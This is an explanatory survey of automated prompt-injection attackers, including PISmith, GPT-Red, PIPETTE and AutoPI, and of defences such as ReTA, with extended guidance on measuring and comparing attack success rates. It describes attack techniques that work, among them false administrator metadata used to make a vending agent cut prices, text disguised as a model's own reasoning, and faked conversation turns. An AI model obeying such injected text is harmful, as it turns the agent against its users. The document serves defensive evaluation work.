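*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary GRPO fails against strong defences in two ways. The attacker can converge on the few injections that happened to work, so its outputs become nearly identical and it stops exploring before it finds anything better. Even if its outputs stay varied, the many failures in each group can outweigh the rare success.

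PISmith adds a correction for each problem. The first rewards varied output only when variety falls below a threshold, because a constant bonus would push the attacker towards gibberish. The second multiplies the advantage of a successful injection by a factor of up to about five. Both corrections weaken as the attacker succeeds more often.

The researchers used 100 question-answering examples to train a small attacker, based on Qwen3-4B, against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model with a trained defence. They then tested the attacker on 13 text benchmarks, mostly covering kinds of task it had not trained on. RL-Hammer, an earlier method in the comparison, gets more rewards early in training by attacking an undefended model alongside the defended one.

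| Training method | ASR, one attempt per case | ASR, ten attempts per case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 5% | 13% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% | 70% |
| PISmith | 87% | 100% |

Without the bonus for variety, PISmith's success rate with one attempt fell to 9%. Without the extra weight on successes, it fell to 57%.

These benchmarks involve no tools, and agents were harder to attack. On AgentDojo with GPT-5-nano, PISmith succeeded in 38% of cases with ten attempts each, while the best fixed text reached 2%. The attacker had trained only on AgentDojo's office workspace. When Yin and colleagues added training tasks from AgentDyn, its success rate on AgentDojo rose to 75%. The 38% therefore reflected the attacker's narrow training more than the agent's robustness. Both figures may also somewhat overstate success on unfamiliar tasks, because the test included the office workspace the attacker had trained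 on.

A trained attacker can also miss a great deal, as PISmith did against the trained defence SecOPD.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

AI companies use automated attackers to harden their models. Google DeepMind described its approach for Gemini in a 2025 report. According to *AutoPI*, the company trains Gemini on many kinds of attacks because a model trained on handwritten attacks may not resist new ones.

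OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, is a much larger effort. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a system that trains the attacker and the defending models together, a method called self-play. It takes ordinary tasks from OpenAI's training data and turns them into attack scenarios:

1. The system picks a task, a defending model and a place where an outsider could write, such as the body of an email.
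2. GPT-Red sees the user's latest message, the original content and a goal, such as stealing a password.
3. It drafts an attack and tries it on the defending model. It sees the result, often including token probabilities, and can revise the draft.
4. It submits a final attack. The earlier drafts don't count.
5. If the attack breaks the rules, for instance by changing something an outsider couldn't reach, GPT-Red gets no reward.
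6. If the attack is valid, GPT-Red earns a reward when it works. The defending model earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so it can't win by refusing everything.

When an attacker and a defender train together, each gives the other harder problems to learn from as it improves. In a smaller experiment with chat instructions, Wallace and colleagues compared this with training against attackers whose weights never changed. Defending models improved fastest and ended up most robust when the attacker was learning too. Some of the more elaborate attacks appeared only late in training.

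In early tests with only one defending model, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. With several models that resisted different attacks, it had to probe each one for weaknesses. In a run against nine fixed models, attacks that beat one model did not always beat the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to its target.

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained it with roughly as much compute as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and describes this as the largest documented safety training run.

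### GPT-Red against people and unfamiliar systems

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI used scenarios from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the defending model. OpenAI replaced the participants' injections with new ones written by its models. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the participants' average success rate with a single untested attempt, and did better when it could test drafts on the defending model. GPT-Red, which could also test drafts, succeeded in far more scenarios than the human attackers.

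The competition's goals and settings differed from those in GPT-Red's training, so its performance there is good evidence that its skill carries over to new tasks. But the organisers had already chosen the scenarios, the goals and the places to plant text. Wallace and colleagues warn that GPT-Red isn't generally better than people, who may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not generate.

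OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on ten unfamiliar data-theft tasks against a coding agent running GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red could move between tasks and use what it learned on one to attack another. Under the same conditions, GPT-5.5 did about as well on the easier tasks but then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks on the harder ones.

A third test targeted a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and took messages from customers on Slack. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The attack used false metadata to make a message look as if it came from a trusted administrator. The test covered only one agent, and few outsiders would have an accurate simulation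 to practise on.

GPT-Red can also write and run code while it works, which lets it design its own search. In a game where the defending model had to protect a secret PIN, GPT-Red learned to narrow down the possibilities with a series of questions. In *Claudini*, AI agents showed a different version of this ability by inventing better gradient attacks than researchers had published.

### What training against GPT-Red did for GPT-5.6

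OpenAI used early versions of GPT-Red in training from GPT-5.2 onwards, and the full version for GPT-5.6. It tested the result in several ways:

- **Stronger attacks.** OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half.
- **New tasks.** OpenAI kept one dataset from each area out of training, along with the whole area of agentic coding. Across these tests and the one with stronger attacks, GPT-5.6 ended up resisting between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.
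- **A new round of attacks.** GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios and succeeded less than 4% of the time. Earlier models did progressively worse.
- **Human attacks.** GPT-5.6 resisted all the attacks in the competition's dataset, after a person corrected one wrong verdict by the judge.

The figure of less than 4% is an average over attempts, so the share of scenarios that GPT-Red broke at least once may be higher. OpenAI ran this test without the extra safeguards that surround its products, so a real attacker might succeed less often.

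GPT-Red discovered that it could write text that looked like the defending model's own reasoning, so that the model mistook the attacker's plan for its own. Ye and colleagues studied this kind of role confusion. In a chat version of the attack, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attempts and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The two models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from training against GPT-Red. But GPT-5.1 had already had substantial training to resist injections, and GPT-Red used this attack in training, so such a large improvement is hard to explain without the training against GPT-Red.

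### The final test needs a different attacker

An agent trained against GPT-Red could learn to ignore instructions from outsiders in general, or only to recognise patterns in GPT-Red's attacks. Either would lower GPT-Red's success rate, so testing with GPT-Red can't show which one the agent learned. Testing on new tasks doesn't solve this if GPT-Red still writes the injections.

GPT-5.6's perfect score on the human attacks is valuable because those attacks came from a different source. But participants wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed and so could not adapt them to it, which is the usual weakness of a fixed suite. There is still no test in which an attacker that played no part in training adapts to the finished model.

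Outside researchers have come close to running one. The attacker in *Climbing the Hill* was trained partly against GPT-5.6-Terra and later succeeded in nearly half of the cases on GPT-6 Luna. The scenarios differ from OpenAI's, so this result doesn't contradict the figure of less than 4%, but it shows that an independent attacker can still find many working injections against a later OpenAI model.

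*AutoPI* reports AgentDojo results for another recent model, Claude Haiku 5.5, against four adaptive attackers from outside Anthropic. Two of the attackers were trained in advance. None of the four succeeded in more than 6 of 97 cases, compared with 4 for the benchmark's fixed attack text. Haiku 5.5 therefore seems much more robust than the smaller open models in most defence papers, at least against these attackers.

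### Does a larger collection of attacks make a better defence?

In November 2026, Zorz reported in the Help Net Security news article *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents trained on a larger set of attacks were easier to hijack. The article describes an experiment from *PIPETTE*, by He, Wang and colleagues (2026).

The researchers used PISmith and RL-Hammer to attack two small models on 560 tasks from AgentDyn, and saved every injection that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. They then trained separate copies of each model on the two collections, using either reinforcement learning or supervised training, in which the model copies examples of safe behaviour.

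They tested each copy on 40 AgentDojo tasks with one fixed and two adaptive attacks, none of them used in training. The table shows how many tasks the best attack succeeded on. The last column is for attacks collected by PIPETTE, the researchers' own method.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's collection | PIPETTE's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
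| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four rows, but two of those differences are only one or two tasks, so most of the evidence comes from the first row. The experiment is good reason to doubt that a larger collection makes a better defence, but it doesn't show that it usually makes a worse one.

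It also compares agents trained on different collections, so it doesn't show that training left an agent worse off than no training. In a pilot experiment, which He and colleagues describe in their paper on reasoning-enabled task alignment, the same team did find that training made an agent more vulnerable to one family of attacks. They trained Qwen3-4B on fixed attacks and on injections from RL-Hammer, most of which followed two templates. The attack success rate for one unfamiliar family rose from 25.7% before training to 30.7% after it. But the average over five unfamiliar families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, so the training helped overall.

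*AutoPI* describes a similar side effect at Anthropic. Training a Claude model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions of it more likely to follow instructions planted in text the user had pasted.

### Rewarding new kinds of attack

He and colleagues suspect that PISmith's extra successes were mostly repeats of the same few strategies. An attacker that succeeds by claiming the user's task is already finished is likely to make the same claim on the next task. PISmith and RL-Hammer both encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that it could satisfy its measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

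PIPETTE measures strategies instead. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, and an algorithm reduces these descriptions to a list of 32 basic strategies. Another model then scores how well the list explains each new injection. If $E$ is this score, from 0 for an entirely new strategy to 1 for a fully familiar one, the attacker's extra reward is

$$r_{\text{coverage}} = \begin{cases} 1 - E & \text{if the injection works} \\ 0 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

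The system rebuilds the list every 25 training steps, so a new strategy soon stops earning the bonus.

In the table above, PIPETTE's collection gave the best defence in every row. But PIPETTE's attacker also broke the most training tasks, and its collection was the largest for both models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of having more attacks. The researchers also haven't checked the scoring model's verdicts against human ones.

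The supervised rows also need caution because training left the Llama agent less able to complete ordinary tasks, and therefore less able to carry out an attacker's. It completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training, but only 15% after supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks and 16% after supervised training on PISmith's.

*AutoPI* aims for varied injections without training an attacker. It starts from a published list of 34 injection techniques, divided into 132 narrower ones. For each case, a language model writes an injection for every entry on the list, then uses feedback from a judge to rewrite those that fail. The paper compares this method with *Climbing the Hill* and with PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies in advance. The table shows results on AgentDojo with Qwen3.6-35B. The success rates are for equal amounts of computation, while the technique counts come from longer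 runs.

| Attacker | Prepared in advance? | Share of cases broken | Techniques that worked, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Climbing the Hill* | Yes | 84.1% | 21 |
| PIMiner | Yes | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, reworking one known injection | No | 68.2% | 20 |
| AutoPI, trying the whole list | No | 42.9% | 31 |

*Climbing the Hill* had the highest attack success rate (ASR), but over 99% of its successful injections claimed authority. An agent that learned to distrust such claims might resist nearly all of these injections and still follow one written in another language, a tactic that worked only for AutoPI.

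AutoPI has an advantage in the last column because the list that guides its attacks is also used to count them. With equal samples of 98 successes, its lead over PIMiner shrinks to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. The researchers haven't trained an agent on AutoPI's attacks, so we don't know whether training on them would produce a better defence.

Variety matters for testing as well as for training. According to *AutoPI*, Google DeepMind found that an attacker that had 150 attempts per scenario and could use any technique broke 40% of scenarios on Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the attacker could only fake a new turn in the conversation, it broke 64%. The unrestricted attacker could have used this technique too, but apparently didn't use it often or well enough. DeepMind now rewards its automated attacker for finding new ways to manipulate a model, not just new wordings.

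### Training agents to check their own actions

Even after training on more varied attacks, an agent must still judge text that the attacker can rewrite. ReTA, the defence that He and colleagues propose, trains an agent to reason about each action before taking it. The agent first identifies anything in the latest tool result that is meant to redirect it, then checks that its planned tool calls follow from the user's request. Training rewards it for resisting the attack, completing the user's task and reasoning in this way.

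In a simpler version of the training on Qwen3-4B, adding the reasoning cut the average success rate of unfamiliar fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%. The success rate of an adaptive search fell less, from 40% to 27.5%.

The researchers tested the full ReTA defence with six adaptive attacks, none of which had supplied its training data. On average, the attacks succeeded in 2.9% of cases on Qwen3-4B and 3.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 12.5% and 5.0% for Meta-SecAlign. The most successful single attack worked in 3 of 40 cases (7.5%). But on Qwen3-4B, the agent completed the user's task less often with ReTA, in 56% of the attacked cases compared with 69% for Meta-SecAlign.

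PIPETTE trains agents to make similar checks and adds feedback on individual tokens to discourage them from abandoning the user's task. An adaptive search for attacks succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B in 70% of cases with no extra training, 30% with SecOPD and 5% with PIPETTE. The PIPETTE-trained agent still completed 93% of ordinary tasks, about as many as before training. But the search used a small model, with 4 billion parameters, to write its attacks. A stronger version of the search had beaten SecOPD in most cases on another benchmark, so it may also beat PIPETTE more than 5% of the time.

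In some of ReTA's failures, the agent correctly described an instruction as untrusted but still carried it out. In others, it refused to use harmless information that the task required. The checks may also do little against a false account number in a bill, because the number looks like information the task requires.

### What human testers still add

Human testers can supply the independent final test that automated training lacks. According to *AutoPI*, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all report results on scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of the participants' attacks. GPT-5.6's perfect score shows how quickly such a set can stop being useful, so people need to keep attacking new models.

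Contests can also reveal which attacks the benchmarks leave out. The work behind AutoPI's list of techniques found that common agent benchmarks cover only two to four of the list's six broad classes. Disguised text, faked conversation structure and social pressure were far more common in people's attacks on a live defence than in researchers' collections of attacks. An automated attacker can practise these techniques once someone has added them to its training, but GPT-Red's developers still expect people to find techniques it would miss.

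## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Against the trained defence SecOPD, the search attack succeeded far more often than PISmith, but it had 80 times as many attempts per case. Both success rates can be correct because they measure different things. Anyone who compares either rate with another defence's, without checking how the attacker got each one, could easily choose the worse defence.

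### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare attack success rates with survival rates in medicine. If 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one, those figures describe the people in the trial, and doctors use them to estimate what would happen to other patients. Doctors would reject a comparison of two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, however many patients took part.

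An ASR is likewise an estimate of a probability, and three choices determine which probability it estimates:

- **The success criterion** says what has to happen for an attack to count, such as money reaching the wrong account.
- **The distribution of goals** says what the attacker wants and how often each goal comes up. For an agent, it also covers the user's requests.
- **The attack conditions** include the attacker's access, information and number of attempts.

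Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a meaningful comparison. The two probabilities must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each test must measure its own probability accurately, which they call measurement validity. A larger sample doesn't help if either requirement fails.

Two attack success rates from the same test aren't always comparable. If a developer has trained a new model on the benchmark's cases, the test no longer measures the same thing. Different tests can also give comparable results. For example, to compare toxic speech in English and French, researchers need one definition of toxicity but different test material for each language.

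### One benchmark, several quantities

Two papers can both report an ASR "on AgentDojo" but use different test cases. Peng and colleagues used a version with 949 cases, 560 of them from the office workspace. Ma and colleagues left out the workspace and used the other 389. Suppose attacks on an agent succeed in 5% of workspace cases and 40% of the rest. Its ASR would be 19% on the full benchmark and 40% on the smaller selection, even though the agent and the attack are the same.

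The success criterion varies too. AgentDojo's own check requires the agent to achieve the attacker's goal with the right details, such as the account number. *SecInfer* (2025) counts an attack as successful if the agent calls the tool that the attacker specified. Taken literally, this rule could count an attack as successful even if the agent correctly pays a bill containing injected instructions, because the user's task and the attacker's require the same tool.

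*Render Before Reading* (2026) reports results under AgentDojo's strict criterion and under a relaxed one that also counts failed attempts at the harmful action. Its tests also show how an agent's prompt can affect the score. With the default prompt, no attack succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5, but the agent often put off payments when the request left out details. The researchers therefore told it that it had enough information to act. Without that change, a defence tested on this agent could have seemed to stop attacks that failed only because the agent hesitated.

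Utility scores can mislead in a similar way. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that in AgentDojo's bill-paying task, the planted text can replace information the agent needs. The agent then fails the user's task even if it ignores the attacker.

### What repeated attempts do to the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues examined Yangsibo Huang and others' comparison of two ways to jailbreak Llama 2 13B Chat. GCG had an attack success rate of 31%, and Huang's method, Generation Exploitation, had 89%. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. It drew 392 replies to each harmful request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while GCG got one reply per request. A request with a 1% chance of working each time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

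Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much sampling settings affect the attack success rate (ASR) by drawing 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings, using two sizes of Llama 2. With one reply per request, the ASR stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings. When a request counted as a success if any of its 49 replies was harmful, the ASR rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made many requests less likely to get a harmful reply, but gave others a small chance where they had almost none before. Over 49 replies, many of those others succeeded at least once.

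They also tested plain repetition, with no jailbreak, on 160 requests from a study by Junjie Chu and others that had compared 17 jailbreak methods. With 50 highly random replies per request, 83% of the requests succeeded on Llama 2 7B Chat. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88% with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but if a new jailbreak can't clearly beat repetition, there is little evidence that the jailbreak itself helps.

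The average after one attempt isn't enough to predict the result after many. If task $t$ has a probability $p_t$ of yielding to each independent attempt, the expected share of $m$ tasks that yield at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$\text{ASR}_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_t)^n\right]$$

Here are two agents with the same single-attempt ASR:

| Chance of success per attempt | ASR, 1 attempt | ASR, 10 attempts | ASR, 100 attempts |
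|---|---|---|---|
| 2% on every task | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 4% on half the tasks, 0% on the others | 2% | 17% | 49% |

A tester would have trouble telling these agents apart after one attempt, or even ten. After 100 attempts, the attack has succeeded on nearly all of one agent's tasks, but it can never succeed on more than half of the other's.

The ranking of two attacks can also change as the number of attempts grows. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared jailbreaks of GPT-4.1-mini. A model trained to write attack texts did better on the first attempt than a method that randomly changes letters. By the 15th attempt the random method was ahead, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the trained model.

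Running 1,000 attempts on every request takes a lot of compute, so Feng and colleagues developed a way to predict the result from 100. They estimate how the chance of success varies across requests, then calculate how many requests would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, their predictions were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes that each request's observed success rate is its true rate, was off by 12.0 points, partly because it treats any request with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible to break.

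The better method instead assumes that every request has some chance of working, so it predicts that every request will work given enough attempts. That would be wrong for the second agent in the table, and for a defence that completely blocks some actions. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, but an attacker who learns from failures may improve faster than it predicts.

### The US government's agent-hijacking tests

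In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The model resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks much better than its predecessor had. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for it, developing them on some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's workspace environment and testing them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one.

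This is a fair comparison of the two attacks, and it shows that the 11% greatly understated the risk. It doesn't show that Claude was more vulnerable than other models, because the red teamers didn't write attacks for the other models. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, so they didn't rely only on something specific to the workspace.

CAISI also repeated attacks with five different goals 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of succeeding in every case, 25 attempts would have broken practically all of them. Some cases must therefore have been very hard to break, as in the second row of the table.

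The five goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Averaging the success rates gives every goal the same weight. CAISI recommends looking at each goal separately, since a rare success at stealing files may matter more than a frequent success at sending a harmless email.

When attackers make enough attempts, whether any of them succeeded is no longer informative. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* discusses the public competition whose attacks Dziemian and colleagues retested, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and broke each of the 13 models at least once. By that measure the models were equally insecure, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between them.

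### When the judge makes mistakes

Even if two tests set out to measure the same probability, a faulty judge can distort the results. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one attempt per case, the expected ASR is

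$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems both succeed 50% of the time, and the judge labels about 80% of the outputs from each correctly. On the first system, the judge recognises 76% of the successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes, which gives an ASR of 46%. On the second, it recognises 90% of the successes and counts 30% of the failures as successes, which gives 60%. The first system looks 14 points safer only because the judge makes different errors on the two systems. Testers therefore need to know how often the judge makes each kind of error on each system, and can't rely on its overall accuracy.

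Real judges have disagreed by much more. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that, according to a simple rule-based judge, succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the order of the two models.

A judge's false positives inflate the measured attack success rate more when the attacker gets more attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies as harmful. If these errors are independent, an attacker with 100 attempts per request will appear to break about 63% of the requests.

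*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four model judges with human labels on 6,642 replies from jailbreak tests and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The Best-of-N attack, which tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, owed much of its apparent success to the judges' false positives. The human labels covered only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most of the obvious refusals, so the judges would probably be more accurate on an ordinary sample. But errors on the flagged replies matter most, because those are the replies that produce a high attack success rate.

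Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can also exploit a model judge. An attack optimised for the judge's score may fool the judge instead of producing real harm, so they checked all their own attacks by hand.

A judge can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that an attack may confuse the judge along with the model, so that the judge labels a harmful reply harmless. They also describe a defence that uses the judge as an output filter. This defence blocks every reply the judge would count as harmful, so its ASR is zero by definition, even if the judge misses many harmful replies.

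### Checking what the agent did

Automatic checks like AgentDojo's avoid many of these problems. According to the survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), four of five prompt-injection benchmarks rely mainly on fixed yes-or-no checks like these.

According to the survey, these checks are coarse. For example, a check for a completed payment gives the same result for an agent that ignored a planted instruction and one that tried to obey it but mistyped the account number. The checks can also contain errors. AgentDojo's automatic checks sometimes failed during Nasr and colleagues' competition, so people ruled on appeals.

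*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses an even simpler check. It plants a unique marker, such as a made-up secret, and counts an attack as successful if the agent's output contains that exact string. A match leaves no doubt that the attack succeeded, but the check misses an agent that reveals the secret in other words. Detecting harm in free text, such as a misleading email, still requires a judge that can assess meaning.

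### What a zero means

If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%. More precisely, a 95% upper bound is the rate at which a run of $n$ failures would have a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For $n = 100$ this gives an upper bound of 2.95%. If the true success rate were that high, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the bound down to 1%, a tester needs 299 failures in a row. A defence with no successes in 100 attempts isn't clearly better than one with three, since chance could easily produce that difference.

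The attempts must be independent for the bound to hold. If a tester sends the same text 100 times to an agent that always responds identically, the 100 failures count as one observation. Ten attempts on each of ten tasks are also weaker evidence about new tasks than one attempt on each of 100 tasks.

An upper bound on an attack's success rate covers only the kind of attack that the tester sampled. *APEX* reports that AutoDojo had no successes in 400 cases, which gives an upper bound of less than 1% if the cases were independent. But AutoDojo was tested with a four-round search by one attacking model, and a better search could succeed far more often.

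### The same attack or the same budget?

Alpay and Alpay argue that attack success rates can't be meaningfully compared if one defence faces a stronger attack than another. AgentSecBench therefore gives every defence the same tasks and planted text. It tests three kinds of harm: obeying an instruction in a document, revealing another customer's secret and choosing a forbidden action. Each attacked case has a harmless version, which shows whether the agent would have produced the marker of a successful attack without the attack.

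Alpay and Alpay's design makes it easy to see what a defence changes. With no defence, 18 of 48 attacks succeeded. With markers around untrusted text, 21 succeeded, and with a combination of filters and access limits, none did. But there were only eight tasks for each kind of harm, on two very small models, so the difference between 18 and 21 could be chance. Even if the 48 attacks were independent, zero successes would only put an upper bound of about 6% on the true success rate. Alpay and Alpay left out attackers who adapt over several turns or disguise their text, and they say that a zero success rate doesn't certify security.

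Fixed tests like this are useful because they take few resources to run and other researchers can repeat them exactly. A developer who changes one part of an agent can rerun the same cases to check whether the change made an old attack work again. Fixed tests also measure protection against people who copy published attacks without adapting them. Nasr and colleagues, who broke all the filters they tested, still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

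Giving two defences the same attack doesn't necessarily test them equally. An attack written to get past one filter is a much harder test for that filter than for its rival. Which defence does better can also depend on the kind of attack. In He and colleagues' tests, PIGuard beat sandwiching against fixed attacks but lost to it against adaptive ones.

A comparison can instead hold the attacker's budget constant. Each defence faces an attacker with the same access, number of attempts and computing power, who optimises a separate attack against it. The attack texts differ, but both success rates measure how often an attacker with these resources can succeed. The comparison is therefore fair by Chouldechova and colleagues' first requirement, just as English and French tests can measure the same kind of toxicity with different material. It also better reflects a developer's choice between defences,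 since a real attacker would adapt to whichever one the developer installed.

Their second requirement is harder to meet, because an equal budget doesn't guarantee an equally good search, as GCG's trouble with SecAlign showed. Budgets are also hard to equalise, because a hundred attempts help an attacker more against a filter that reveals its confidence score than against one that reveals nothing. That extra help is part of the defence's weakness if the real product would reveal the score, but the test is unfair to the defence if only the tester can see it.

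Attacks chosen to suit each defence, like those of Nasr and colleagues, can refute claims of robustness, but they aren't enough to rank defences. To rank them, testers can run the same search methods on every defence and compare the best result for each. They can then try every successful text on all the other defences. If a text written for defence A succeeds against defence B more often than the attack fitted to B, the fitted attack was too weak, and the tester should improve it before ranking the two.

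## What should a red-team report on a defence state?

Readers can tell whether two attack success rates are comparable only if the testers report how they measured them. Most of the items below come from reporting guidance that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. Later work on language models added better measures of usefulness and false alarms, ways to let other people attack a defence, and drawbacks specific to agents. Carlini and colleagues ask people not to follow their list mechanically, and note that some of the strongest defences they knew of didn't meet every item.

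### The system and the attacker

Testers should first state exactly what they attacked: the agent's model and its version, the defence and its settings, and any other active safeguards. Small differences can reverse a result. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an OpenAI model's protections against biological misuse. With the classifiers around the model switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Both variants fit the description "GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers", so that description alone doesn't tell readers which one was tested.

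The report also needs a **threat model**. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to test or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could change the model's weights. The threat model limits what counts as breaking the defence. If a filter's developer claims only that it stops attacks in text, an attack hidden in an image doesn't refute the claim, though it may be an important discovery.

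Testers should say what the attacker knows and can access, and what the defender keeps secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. A new random key for each document could meet both conditions. A filter's fixed threshold would not, because an attacker could work it out by sending the filter many texts and seeing which ones get through.

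### The attack and its budget

"Adaptive" can describe anything from one reworded sentence to weeks of work, so testers should explain **how they fitted the attack to the defence**. Carlini and colleagues say testers should attack the whole defence at once and ask why existing attacks might fail against it. They see no reason to study an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and David Wagner once used such an attacker to show that some defences failed even against it. They later regretted not stating that purpose clearly, and asked others not to cite the work to justify such weak tests.

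Adapting an attack to a defence that limits actions requires other methods. In the protocol from *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, the attacker knows the policy. Besides optimising the injected text, they can forge information about where data came from, persuade the user to approve a harmful action, or look for side channels, which leak information indirectly.

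The report should state the attacker's budget, including attempts per task, optimisation steps, inserted tokens, compute and human time. Testers should report success rates at several budgets, since a single figure doesn't show whether a more patient attacker would do better. They should also report the attack's settings, because poorly chosen settings can make a search fail.

The report should also describe **failed attacks**, so that other testers know what to try differently and readers can judge a score of zero. In the test of Progent, no attack worked in the office workspace, even without a defence. The LaunchSafe researchers examined the record of one task, in which the user asked about appointments, and found that the agent had received the planted instruction but ignored it and answered the question. The agent could also achieve three of the six attacker goals when asked directly.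 A misplaced injection or an impossible goal therefore can't fully explain the zero.

Finally, testers should say whether they tested the defence with **the same attacker used to train it**. Carlini and colleagues warn that once a defence has been trained on the strongest known attack, a different attack may work better against it.

### What the defence costs

Testers should run the same attacks on the undefended agent to show what the defence adds, and report how many ordinary tasks the agent completes with and without the defence. If a defence has several parts, Carlini and colleagues also recommend testing it with parts removed.

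Jia and colleagues criticise a common measure of **utility**, the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judging model prefers the defended model's answer to a reference model's. Similar win rates for the defended and undefended models don't show that the defence did no harm, as developers often conclude, because both models could be beating a weak reference while answering most questions badly. Jia and colleagues therefore also measure absolute utility by comparing answers with known correct ones.

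For detectors, they ask for two error rates:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\text{harmless texts flagged}}{\text{all harmless texts}} \qquad \text{FNR} = \frac{\text{injections missed}}{\text{all injections}}$$

The false positive rate (FPR) measures false alarms, and the false negative rate (FNR) measures missed attacks. Many papers instead report the AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a random injection a higher score than a random harmless text. Suppose every harmless text scores below 0.2, every injection scores between 0.3 and 0.4, and the detector flags anything above 0.5. Its AUC is a perfect 1, but it misses every attack. In the LaunchSafe study, Attention Tracker had an AUC of 1.00 on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of injections on a set of multiple-choice questions.

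For defences that limit actions, the study's protocol also measures how often the agent asks the user to approve something and how much extra computing the checks need.

### How the testers counted

Testers should describe the **judge** and how often it makes each kind of error. They should also verify automatic checks, whose results can be misread. AgentDojo's "security" result marks a successful attack, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the agent stayed secure. The LaunchSafe researchers checked the meaning by confirming that the figure fell when they turned Progent on. Reading the label backwards would have turned the undefended agent's 26% attack success rate into 74%.

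Testers should also report how many times they repeated the search and how much the results varied. The variation shows how far a single lucky or unlucky search could have changed the result.

### A sample report

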